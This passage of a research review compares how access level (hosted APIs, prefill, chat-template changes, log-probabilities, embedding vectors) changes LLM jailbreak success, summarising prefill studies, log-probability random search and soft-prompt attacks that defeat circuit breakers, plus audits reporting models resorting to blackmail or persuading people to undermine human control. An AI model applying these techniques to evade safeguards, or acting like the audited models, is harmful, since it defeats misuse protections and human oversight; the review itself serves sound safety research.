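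Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model but have different safeguards, and its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes the same arrangement. An organisation with access to both Fable and Mythos could run the same attacks on each and attribute any difference in the results to the safeguards.

The public figures are narrower for now. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the models. This is little evidence about other techniques, and it doesn't show how often an attacker who retries would get through. Banning an account after a few blocked messages would prevent most retries, but a per-message success rate doesn't reflect that protection.

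Fable 5's fallback to an older Claude model can also mislead a tester. Eduard Kovacs of the news site SecurityWeek reported that when Anthropic examined one researcher's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, it concluded that some of the outputs came from another model. The company said the rest contained only general information already public. The choice of requests also affects what a test measures. Anthropic has published a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't designed to stop, and a test that uses requests the classifiers aren't designed to stop mostly measures the model's own refusals.

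### The same weights on another host or in another mode

When a benchmark includes both hosted and downloadable models, its results depend on which safeguards it counts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index on 1 December, tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This matches what a motivated attacker could get from each. As a result, a filter can put a proprietary model above an open-weight model with better refusal training. The index separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model to help readers see which safeguard was responsible.

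The API can account for a very large share of refusals. *RefusalBench* put the same biological research prompts to 19 models in May 2026, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's API than elsewhere, with wide uncertainty (roughly 6 to 78 times after allowing for similar behaviour within each model). Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same policy code, so the study attributes the difference to the way users reach the models and not to the weights.

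Agarwal's August 2026 audit compared two hosted versions of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published in July. Moonshot's own version ran with its filter active and reasoning turned on, while a copy of the official weights hosted by another company, Together, ran with no filter and reasoning turned off. Moonshot's version refused 70% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 4% for Together's. It refused 98% of harmful prompts, compared with 86.5% for Together's.

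The filter caused much of the 70%, since Moonshot returned an empty reply instead of a written refusal to most of the harmless prompts. Filters can also distort tests of knowledge. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 26.4% on a biology test because Anthropic's filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions. It scored 65.1% on the questions that reached it.

Other differences between the two versions of K3 are harder to explain, because both the filter and the reasoning setting changed and the audit can't separate their effects. In a scenario that tests for blackmail, K3 resorted to it in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on Together's, depending on the judge. When asked to persuade someone to help undermine human control, it tried in 7% of cases on Moonshot's service and 95% on Together's. Agarwal treats the Moonshot figures as a lower bound on bad behaviour.

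Turning reasoning on or off can by itself substantially change a jailbreak's success rate. On 179 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, one reusable jailbreak succeeded against Kimi K2.5 99% of the time with reasoning off and 24% with it on. With K3, turning reasoning on reduced the rate from 20% to 0%, and K3's reasoning text identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the rate rose from 92% to 99% with reasoning on.

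Separating the effect of the filter from the effect of reasoning in the K3 audit would take four runs, one for each combination of the two being on or off. Anyone with enough hardware could do the two unfiltered runs on the published weights. The other two would have to go through Moonshot, which runs the filter.

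## What changes when the attacker controls the raw tokens?

A chat user who wants a model to open its answer in a particular way has to persuade it to. Someone with raw token access can write the opening themselves. To see why this helps, take a harmful answer $h$ and split its probability after the first $k$ tokens:

$$P_M(h \mid x) = P_M(h_{1:k} \mid x)\cdot P_M(h_{k+1:} \mid x, h_{1:k})$$

The first factor is the chance that the model opens this way when it reads request $x$, and the second is the chance that it continues from that opening. Normally both factors matter, but with a prefill the attacker supplies the opening, so only the second does.

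Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request 0.1% of the time and, once it has started, completes the answer 80% of the time. It gives a harmful answer in 0.08% of normal replies, but in about 80% of replies where the attacker has prefilled a similar opening. If refusal training had also lowered the completion rate, the model would often stop partway and prefilling would achieve much less.

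### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

The best-known evidence that training mostly changes the first factor comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety alignment shallow if it changes a model's output mainly over the first few tokens. To test for this, they compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models, which had no safety training. They gave each pair 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and at each position $k$ in the answer they calculated

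$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

KL divergence measures how much two models' predictions for the next token differ, and is zero if they are identical. Between the chat model and the base model, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. After reading the start of a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the rest much as the base model did. As the researchers prefilled more of the harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

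Choosing the first words of a reply can also make a model refuse. The base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests. Starting each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced those rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. A model can therefore look safe after learning only to open with a refusal, because it has already learned from ordinary text how to continue one.

Common training methods do little to teach a model more than that. People who write example replies rarely write one that starts to help and then stops. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on replies the model generates itself, and a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never generates the harmful openings that would be penalized.

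Qi and colleagues argue that shallow alignment also explains attacks that need less access. Gradient searches such as GCG typically look for extra text that makes a compliant opening likely, and an attacker who resends a request many times may get such an opening by chance. Fine-tuning exploits the same weakness. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed its predictions most at the first few tokens.

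One proposed remedy was to train models on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This often made them more robust to prefill, gradient-search and random-sampling attacks.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and inserts them partway through a reply. The model's internal states at those markers separate harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation improves as the reply gets longer. The states at the reply's last token give a much weaker signal. A model that is writing something harmful may therefore still carry a usable signal that it should stop. But whoever runs the model has to insert the markers, and an attacker running it locally can leave them out.

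*ShallowDefend* (2026) still trains the model to decide early, but replaces the refusal phrase with a written assessment of the request, followed by an explicit decision that controls the rest of the reply. The training's effect is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The paper argues that this removes the single weak point of shallow alignment. But an attacker who can write the start of the reply could, in principle, write both the assessment and a decision to comply. A very similar attack has already worked on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models.

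### Fifty models with and without a prefill

That attack was part of a February 2026 study by Struppek and colleagues, the largest study of prefill so far. They tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared openings using 23 strategies, with five variants of each. An uncensored version of Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote most of the openings.

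A response counted as harmful only if both judges agreed that it was. One judge scored the response's helpfulness from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as harmful. The judges saw the request and the model's continuation but not the opening the attacker wrote, so the attacker's text could not count as a harmful answer.

The baseline is the most useful part of the design. The researchers sent each request 115 times without a prefill, to match the 23 × 5 attempts with one. Both conditions also used the same weights, requests and judges, and neither involved a provider's filter, so the comparison isolates the effect of access better than most other studies do.

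The best single strategy, with five attempts per request, had a success rate of 74% on Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and over 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and gpt-oss-120b. Using all 23 strategies brought the rate close to 100% on almost every model. The lowest rate was 75%, on Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, and in one Qwen3 family they were less robust.

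DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful response to 83% of the requests without any prefill, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. A test that reported only the prefill result would have made R1 look severely vulnerable to prefilling, when its main problem was that it often complied if someone asked enough times. Prefilling may help more when an attacker makes only a few attempts, since the best prefill strategy exceeded 90% with five attempts, while plain requests needed 115 to reach 83%. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more reliably without a prefill, so most of their increase comes from the extra access.

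The study measures what prefill adds to a plain request, but someone with chat access can also try jailbreaks. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a public jailbreak worked on every request, so prefill could add nothing to chat access.

Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on what the attacker can read. Struppek and colleagues placed most of the openings at the start of the model's reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, a successful attack usually produced the harmful content there, and the model often refused afterwards in its final answer. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning was well organised and detailed, often with step-by-step instructions or code. Someone running the model locally can read all of it. If a hosted service accepted a prefill but hid the reasoning, its user might see only the refusal.

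Errors by the judges are a smaller concern. The researchers checked some responses by hand and found a few errors in both directions, which didn't seem to affect the overall pattern. They did not verify that the harmful answers were correct, and most of their requests were for general information, so the results are weaker evidence about help with difficult technical tasks.

### What makes one opening work better than another

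Recent models no longer comply after just any agreeable opening, as they would if their refusals depended only on the first few words of the response. Across six of these models, openings that expressed a generic willingness to help succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. Mentioning the subject of the request raised this to 47.1%, and openings that imitated internal system messages reached 73.7%. Openings that disrupted the text, for example by reversing it, did badly. The newer models' refusals seem to depend somewhat less on the first few words than those of the models Qi and colleagues tested, though that earlier test prefilled parts of real harmful answers, which is a stronger attack than a few agreeable words.

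Attackers can do better by tailoring the opening to a particular model. Gpt-oss-120b normally begins its reasoning with a short check of whether the request is allowed, and it mostly rejected openings placed there. The researchers wrote an imitation of that check which concluded that the request was safe, and they did the equivalent for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

| Model | Opening | Strategies | Success rate |
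|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Generic, in the reasoning | All 23 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Generic, in the final answer, after an empty reasoning stage | All 23 | At least 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Imitation of the model's own safety check | One | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Generic, in the reasoning | Best single one | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Generic, in the reasoning | All 23 | 75% |
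| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Imitation of the model's own reasoning about harm | One | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | The same, with the reasoning cut short | One | 83.8% |

Qwen3-Next Thinking's 75% was therefore a lower bound, and a single tailored attack exceeded it. The researchers say they did little prompt engineering for these attacks, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

The tailored openings also reduce the model's abilities less than generic ones do. Gpt-oss-120b normally scores 96.2% on a set of 500 maths problems. Skipping its reasoning and using a generic opening lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy, while the imitation safety check lowered it by 4.8. The success rate doesn't capture this difference, which matters for any harmful task that requires reasoning rather than recall. On Qwen3-Next, most generic openings reduced accuracy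 little or not at all.

The researchers also compared prefill with editing a model's weights to remove refusals, using "abliterated" copies of three models. These copies gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of requests, similar to prefill with all 23 strategies. An AI judge preferred the prefilled answers from gpt-oss-120b in 86.9% of comparisons, but preferred the edited model's answers for Qwen3-Next Instruct (85.8%) and Qwen3-Next Thinking (92.2%). On some models, then, an attacker loses little by using prefill instead of editing the weights.

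A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone else wrote the start of its reply. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that this could undermine safety studies that rely on prefilling. A model might look robust because it notices a crude opening, but fail when the opening matches its usual style. The success of the imitations fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the imitations also contained a reason to comply.

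### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a reusable opening

Most of the 23 strategies needed another model to write new text for each request. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that one short opening, reused for every request, was enough for Moonshot's newest model. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With the opening, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%, and the attack worked in every threat area tested.

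Ordinary differences in judging could hardly explain such a large jump. Almost all of the model's apparent safety depended on who wrote the first few lines of the answer. Anyone who obtains the attacker's opening can reuse it without skill or a second model, so a 99.4% success rate from one opening is more worrying than a similar rate that takes 115 tailored attempts per request.

As in the February study, though, the comparison is with direct requests, not the best chat jailbreak. A reusable chat jailbreak failed completely on the earlier Kimi K3 with reasoning turned on. This suggests that prefill may add a lot on this family of models, but K3.1 Pro is a different version. Moonshot also reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), which may make its help with cyberattacks less useful even when it complies.

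### Changing the chat template

Prefill adds text to the assistant's turn but keeps the conversation's format. An attacker who controls the raw tokens can also change the format by leaving out role markers, replacing them or putting them where they don't belong. Developers train a model to refuse in conversations that follow its chat template, and that training may carry over poorly to text that doesn't. Without a template, the input looks more like the plain documents that the base model learned to continue.

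Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) named this weakness in *ChatBug*. One of their attacks changed or dropped the expected format, and the other extended the user's message into the assistant's turn, which amounts to a prefill. Both got harmful responses from aligned models and made existing jailbreaks more effective. The paper covers eight models that are now old, so it is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how common it is today. Training against the attacks helped but noticeably reduced the quality of the model's ordinary answers.

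The internal signals in *Any-Depth Alignment* suggest one reason the format matters. If the signal that a conversation is harmful is clearest at the markers that open the assistant's turn, removing or moving those markers may weaken whatever depends on that signal. However, the paper measured this by adding markers, not by removing them.

The gpt-oss models in the table, which use separate channels for reasoning and for the final answer, provide more recent evidence. When Struppek and colleagues presented the reasoning channel as already finished and empty, the success rate with generic openings rose from 25% to at least 99%. Removing the channel altogether also gave high success rates, but the answers were usually less detailed. Neither test isolates the effect of the format, because the opening also moved from the reasoning to the final answer. A cleaner experiment would change the markers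 without adding any opening text.

Not all newer models respond to the format this way. When the researchers inserted the marker that ends the reasoning stage in Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next, the models largely ignored it and reasoned anyway. Developers can apparently make a model less sensitive to a particular change, but an attacker who controls the raw tokens can try many other changes.

Formatting mistakes like those AdversariaLLM corrected can also distort tests of downloaded models even when the tests aren't about templates. A hosted chat service prevents these mistakes because the provider adds the template markers.

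### What a provider gains by withdrawing prefill

On a hosted model, prefill is a feature the provider can switch off. Ted Sanders of OpenAI wrote in an undated Alignment Forum comment that OpenAI disabled it for safety, even though customers love the control it gives them, and he urged Anthropic to do the same. A reply on Anthropic's behalf gave one reason for keeping it: "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill". This is a reasonable defence if the classifiers work, since they can check the answer for harmful content no matter who wrote its opening. But UK AISI's automated attack showed that they can fail.

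When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, it dropped support for prefilling in the new model (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). In the model's system card, Anthropic calls the feature "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". Developers lost a convenient way to skip introductions, fix the format of a reply and keep a character consistent in role-play. They could still fix the format with structured outputs, which Anthropic had finished testing a week before the launch. Structured outputs make a reply follow a set format without letting the developer write its first words.

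Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its API, describes a narrow exception that remains. If one model refuses partway through a reply, a developer can ask another to continue from the partial text. Anthropic issues a single-use code that expires after five minutes and works only with the original request and the exact text the first model produced, so the developer can't freely choose the opening.

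Withdrawal blocks only one way of writing in the assistant's name. API customers also send the earlier turns of a conversation, and they can invent turns in which the model has already helped with something harmful. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 is still vulnerable to this, though less than other models. Since September 2026, requests to some newer Claude models have been checked for changes to anything that comes before a block of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says this check applies when a request includes such a block, but a conversation invented from scratch need not include one.

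Kien Do of TrendAI Research tested a fake acceptance in the assistant's message on 11 models from four providers. Three of the models blocked it at the API. Every model that accepted it was at least partly vulnerable, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the worst at 15.7%. Do counts GPT-4o among the models that accepted a prefill, which seems to contradict Sanders. Both could be right if OpenAI's API treated the fake message as a completed turn and had the model begin a new one. GPT-4o would then have faced an invented turn, which is a weaker attack than a true prefill, where the model has to continue the text.

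Do's highest figure is far below the near-100% rates on open-weight models, but this doesn't show that hosted models resist prefill, because Do used only one technique. Struppek and colleagues used 23, and a simple acceptance was among their weaker openings. Changes over time can also mislead. If a tester ran the same prefill attack on Claude before and after the withdrawal, its success rate would fall to zero even if the two models had identical weights.

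Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer prevent prefilling. The tokens a model reads don't show whether the model or someone else wrote them, so software that can run the model normally can also run it with a prefill. The developer or a hosting company could remove the option from its own API, but a person with the weights could add it back in a few lines of code.

The remaining defence is training that makes the model refuse even after a harmful opening, which has to work before release. Struppek and colleagues note in their DeepSeek-V4-Pro test that a developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. Releasing a better-trained successor doesn't remove those copies, so once someone shares an opening that works, others can keep using it on them.

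## What does seeing the model's output probabilities add?

Log-probabilities help an attacker search for a prompt that works, because they show how close a failed attempt came.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening its reply to a harmful request with an agreeable word, and a change to the prompt doubles that to 2 in 10,000. Someone who sees only replies will almost certainly miss the improvement. If they send each version 100 times, there is a 97% chance that neither gets a single agreeable opening. Telling the two versions apart reliably would take about 235,000 replies to each (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). Someone who can see the word's log-probability needs one query per version, because

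$$\ln(0.0002) - \ln(0.0001) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

and a score that moves from −9.21 to −8.52 is easy to notice. The attacker keeps the change and tries another. Twelve doublings bring the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 41%, and for the first six of them fewer than 1 reply in 100 would look any different.

The example slightly understates how useful text is, since an attack like PAIR can also use the wording of a refusal to improve its next prompt. It also treats an agreeable first word as success. In practice, the search only makes an agreeable opening more likely, and the attacker still needs the model to go on to give a harmful answer.

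### Random search in 2024

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used output probabilities to guide an attack. They put each request into a hand-written template and added a string of tokens. Their program changed a few tokens in the string at random, kept the change if the log-probability of an agreeable first word went up, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. For difficult requests, they often started from a string that had already worked on an easier one. The method needs no gradients, so it also worked on OpenAI's hosted models, which had shown log-probabilities since December 2023.

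They tested 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4 gave the reply the maximum score for harmfulness.

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With search from an earlier successful string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | Not reported | 96% |
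| GPT-4o, template rewritten for it | 72% | Not reported | 100% |

On GPT-4o and R2D2, changing the template's wording raised the success rate more than random search using log-probabilities did. The GPT-4o row leaves out an earlier attempt in which the standard template scored 0% and search barely improved it. Rewriting the template, which requires no log-probabilities, raised the rate to 72%, and search then raised it to 100%. On R2D2, a model trained to resist strings found by gradient search, random search raised the standard template's rate from 8% to 12%, while a different template scored 90% before any search.

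On the Llama models, the template alone failed, and nearly all of the attack's success came from the search. Even there, we can't credit the whole gain to log-probabilities, because the search also made thousands of extra queries. A cleaner test would compare two searches with the same template and number of queries, one guided by log-probabilities and the other only by the replies.

*Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a search without a template and found that it made attacks much more successful. The search chose from a small set of special characters. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain requests and requests with randomly chosen characters both succeeded 0% of the time, while requests with characters chosen by the search succeeded 80% of the time. On three older open-weight models, the search succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, compared with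 2% to 28% for random characters. The method took a lot of computation, with up to five rounds of searching and 10,000 steps per search.

### Attacking Claude without log-probabilities

Anthropic didn't expose log-probabilities for the Claude models of the time, so Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run the search on them. They first tried strings they had found by searching on GPT-4. These worked on 96% to 100% of requests for four Claude models and on none for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. They then combined their template with prefill, which Anthropic's API still allowed. This worked on every request for all six models without any search.

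The Claude 2.1 figure is less certain than the others. The attack took up to 100 attempts per request, and the researchers found that GPT-4 had wrongly counted several of the model's replies as harmful. The case of Claude 3 Opus is clearer. Withholding log-probabilities blocked the direct search, and the borrowed strings failed, but an attacker who could write the start of the reply needed neither. One kind of access can substitute for another, so a provider that restricts only one may gain little.

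### Later comparisons

In *JailbreakRadar*, the log-probability search succeeded on 100% of 160 requests to DeepSeek-V3. This is weak evidence that log-probabilities help, because a fixed jailbreak prompt copied from the internet also scored 100%, PAIR scored 92% and the unmodified requests scored 49%. On GPT-4, the search did slightly worse than PAIR, with 74% against 80%.

The search clearly led on Llama 3, scoring 88% against 46% for PAIR and 0% for the copied prompt. It also scored 88% on Llama 2, the highest of the 17 attacks, but Chouldechova and colleagues nearly matched that result by sending each plain request 50 times. The comparison allowed only 50 changes to each prompt, far fewer than the original 10,000, so a long search can't explain these scores.

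Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens prompts, stopped the search almost completely, cutting its average success rate across nine models from 87% to 0%. PAIR's fell only from 64% to 56%. The search keeps its hand-written template in every prompt, which makes the prompts resemble known jailbreaks, while PAIR writes varied, natural-sounding text. With this filter in place, PAIR was the stronger attack even though it needed less access. Llama Guard 3 was less effective against the search, reducing its success rate to 10%, and OpenAI's moderation tool had no effect on it.

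The 0% result comes from an attack that did not try to avoid the filter. The filter is a separate classifier, so the search cannot use the model's log-probabilities to find prompts that get past it. An attacker could still change the template, and Andriushchenko and colleagues expect that their methods could be adapted to attack filters too.

Park and colleagues, in their August 2026 study, ran three attacks with different access on the same seven open-weight models. These are the success rates with no added system prompt:

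| Model | PAIR (chat only) | Random search (log-probabilities) | AutoDAN (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 92% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 98% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 36% | 96% | 82% |

The attacks used the same requests, judge and sampling temperature, but each ran at its own default settings, which allow random search thousands of queries and PAIR far fewer. PAIR also used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write its prompts, so a better attacker model might have raised its scores. The jump from 0% to 88% on Llama-3-8B is large enough to matter, but it reflects the combined effect of access to log-probabilities and a bigger query budget.

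The last column doesn't show what gradients add, because AutoDAN, though classed as a white-box attack, improves hand-written prompts with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the better ones. Someone with the weights can also run the other two attacks. When those are counted, Llama-2-7B is the only model for which access to the weights gives a higher lower bound than access to log-probabilities, 16% rather than 4%.

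Llama-2-7B is also the model on which the studies disagree most. Random search scored 100% on it in the original paper, 88% in *JailbreakRadar* and 2% in Park and colleagues' tests, even though the first and last used 50 requests from the same benchmark and a GPT-4 judge that required the top score. One possible reason is that the search fits its string to the exact text around it. When Park and colleagues added a system prompt that cast the model as a creative writing coach, the rate rose to 86%. Another possible reason is that they set the temperature to zero, which removes the benefit of drawing several replies to the same prompt. Whatever the cause, the 2% is a poor estimate of what an attacker can achieve with log-probabilities on this model.

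### Who shows log-probabilities, and how many

DeepSeek and some GPT-6 models still return log-probabilities, and DeepSeek returns up to 20 per position. The limit matters because attackers can see the probability of their chosen word only if it is among those returned. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not find a limit of 20 a serious obstacle, since the template could usually push the word into the top 20.

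An API that returns only the score of the word the model chose would be much less useful to an attacker than one that lists several. When the model refuses, the attacker would see only the refusal's probability. In the earlier example, that probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.9998 when the chance of compliance doubles. Its logarithm changes by about 0.0001, while the logarithm of the compliance probability changes by 0.69. Noise could easily hide such a small change. GPT-4 Turbo returned varying log-probabilities when the researchers sent it the same query 1,000 times, even at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed.

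OpenAI's limits on how many log probabilities a user can request have varied by model. A user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for 20 worked on GPT-4.1 nano. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread from early 2026, one user got up to five on GPT-5.1 but only one on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, where requesting more caused a server error. Another user later got a request for 20 to work on GPT-5.4 but not on its mini version. Some of these limits look like software faults rather than safety policy.

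Other restrictions are deliberate. For some GPT-5 models, the API returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A plausible technical reason is that a reasoning model writes its reasoning before it answers, so the probability of the answer's first word depends on the reasoning it happened to produce. That probability could change a lot between identical queries, which would also make it a worse guide for a search.

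Safety may be another reason providers restrict log-probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's decision not to offer them fits its models' reputation for safety. They also describe a change at OpenAI that disabled two earlier attacks. Those attacks relied on a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely, and OpenAI stopped that setting from affecting the reported log-probabilities. Providers also have a commercial reason for restricting log-probabilities, which help competitors train a copy of the model with fewer queries.

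### Does hiding them make a model safer?

Hiding log-probabilities makes successful prompts harder to find, but it wouldn't change the worst case if attackers had unlimited attempts. Any prompt that works for an attacker who sees log-probabilities also works for a chat user who doesn't, provided that the model and safeguards are the same and the tokeniser turns the text into the same tokens.

Making an attack more expensive can still help, because real attackers have limited budgets. Sending thousands of similar harmful queries costs money and gives the provider many chances to notice the account and ban it. But the attacker doesn't have to search on the target model. *JailbreakRadar* also took prompts that the search had found on Vicuna, an open-weight model, and sent them to other models. On GPT-4 they scored 71%, compared with 74% for searching on GPT-4 itself, so hiding GPT-4's log-probabilities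 would have made almost no difference for these requests.

On Llama 3, the borrowed prompts scored 36%, slightly below the 39% for plain requests, while searching on the model directly scored 88%. Hiding log-probabilities would give real protection to a hosted model that behaved like Llama 3, at least against this attack. It wouldn't work for Llama 3 itself, because anyone can download the model and read its log-probabilities.

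The protection from hiding log-probabilities also depends on attackers having no easier route. If DeepSeek removed log-probabilities from its API, the public jailbreak that worked on every request to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in tests by Struppek and colleagues would still work, because it needs only the user's message. For Claude 3 Opus, the easier route was prefill, which Anthropic's newer models don't accept.

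## What does access to embeddings and activations add?

An attacker guided by log-probabilities has to guess a change to the prompt, run the model and see whether the score improved. Someone who runs the model locally can also compute gradients, which show how to improve the score before testing any change. Gradients are only a rough guide for text, because a gradient might point to a slight shift in one token's vector, and there is usually no other token at the shifted position. GCG and similar attacks therefore use gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then run the model to test them, sometimes thousands of times per request.

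An attacker with embedding access can give the model vectors adjusted by gradient descent, even if they don't match any token. An attacker limited to text must choose among about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, with no smooth path from one string to the next. With 20 free vectors of 4,096 numbers each, gradient descent can adjust all 81,920 numbers at every step.

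### Free vectors and a target reply

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, built an attack on this idea. They kept the weights fixed, added a few free vectors $e$ after the request $x$, and chose a target reply $y$ of $m$ tokens, an agreeable opening that restates the request. Gradient descent then looks for the vectors that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(e) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_M\big(y_j \mid \mathcal{E}(\mathcal{T}(x)),\, e,\, y_{<j}\big)$$

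The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its response with the target text. A prefill supplies such an opening directly, while this attack gets the model to write it. The researchers did not limit how far the vectors could move because they wanted to see the worst case.

In the February 2024 preprint, the attack succeeded on nearly 100% of 520 requests to most of the models tested. With 20 free vectors, its success rate on Llama 2 was 68.5% when only the first response that matched the target counted, and 100% when any response during the optimisation counted. The researchers checked the output at every tenth of 200 steps, so the higher figure allows 20 tries per request.

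The preprint's main judge was a keyword check, which can mistake harmful answers for refusals. On Mistral-7B, attacks that used one set of vectors for all requests stalled at a 97.7% success rate, and the preprint lists twelve requests that kept failing, all of which contain the word "illegal" or "legally". Keyword checks often treat "illegal" as a sign of refusal, so the judge may have rejected answers for repeating the request. The appendix also describes generating text after the request, the free vectors and the target. If the researchers inserted the target themselves, the attack included a prefill, which would account for some of its success.

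The conference version of the paper replaced the keyword check with a trained classifier, and Schwinn and colleagues again reported a 100% success rate on every model, counting 20 checks per request. Two of the models were trained with circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful text. The best text attack tested on these two succeeded on 23.3% of requests to one and 0% to the other. The embedding attack succeeded on every request to both, though it needed up to 2,000 steps instead of 200.

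That is good evidence that embedding access can defeat a defence that holds against text attacks. On the three models without circuit breakers, embedding access showed no such gain, because the template and random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues also scored 100%. The embedding attack was faster on those models, taking just over a second on average, while the text attacks took at least three and a half minutes.

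Success rates this high make it hard to compare defences. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". To measure any difference between defences, the paper limits the attacker to a fraction of each embedding vector, in one case 112 of the 3,584 numbers that Google's Gemma 2 9B uses to represent each token.

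### The same attack under stricter judges

The embedding attack looks weaker in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, which counted a reply as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it so. The study judged one final reply per request, not any of 20. These are the success rates on 520 requests:

| Model | Text suffix (GCG) | Added free vectors (Schwinn and colleagues' attack) | Changes to the request's own vectors |
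|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 29.0% | 46.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 37.5% | 49.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5% | 18.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.5% | 18.1% | 75.6% |

The first two attacks both use gradients and differ mainly in whether the attacker writes text or vectors. Writing vectors instead of text raised the success rate by 10 to 17 percentage points on three models and lowered it by five on the fourth. A keyword check would have put the success rate of the added vectors on Llama-3.2-3B at 82.7% instead of 18.1%. Across the study, the replies that the keyword check wrongly counted as successes included endless repetition, a refusal in Chinese, and a list of baking ingredients in answer to a request about explosives.

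The last column shows the study's own attack, which made up to four passes at each request, each with a different target, while the other attacks made one. The study tracked progress between passes only by keyword. On that measure, the attack's first pass scored lower than the added vectors on three of the four models, so the extra passes may account for much of its lead.

The attack changes the embedding vectors so little that rounding each one to the nearest token recovers the original harmful request exactly. Someone limited to chat could type that request, but it would lack the changes that made the attack work.

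### Random noise against five other attacks

In October 2026, Dubey and colleagues compared their noise attack with five others on the 100 requests of a standard benchmark, JailbreakBench. They ran every method 20 times per request and counted the attack as successful on that request if any run produced a harmful reply. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies, and the researchers read every reply it marked as unsafe.

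| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-4-mini | GLM-4-9B | SmolLM3-3B | Mistral-7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8% | 13% | 16% | 56% | 97% | 99% | 48% |
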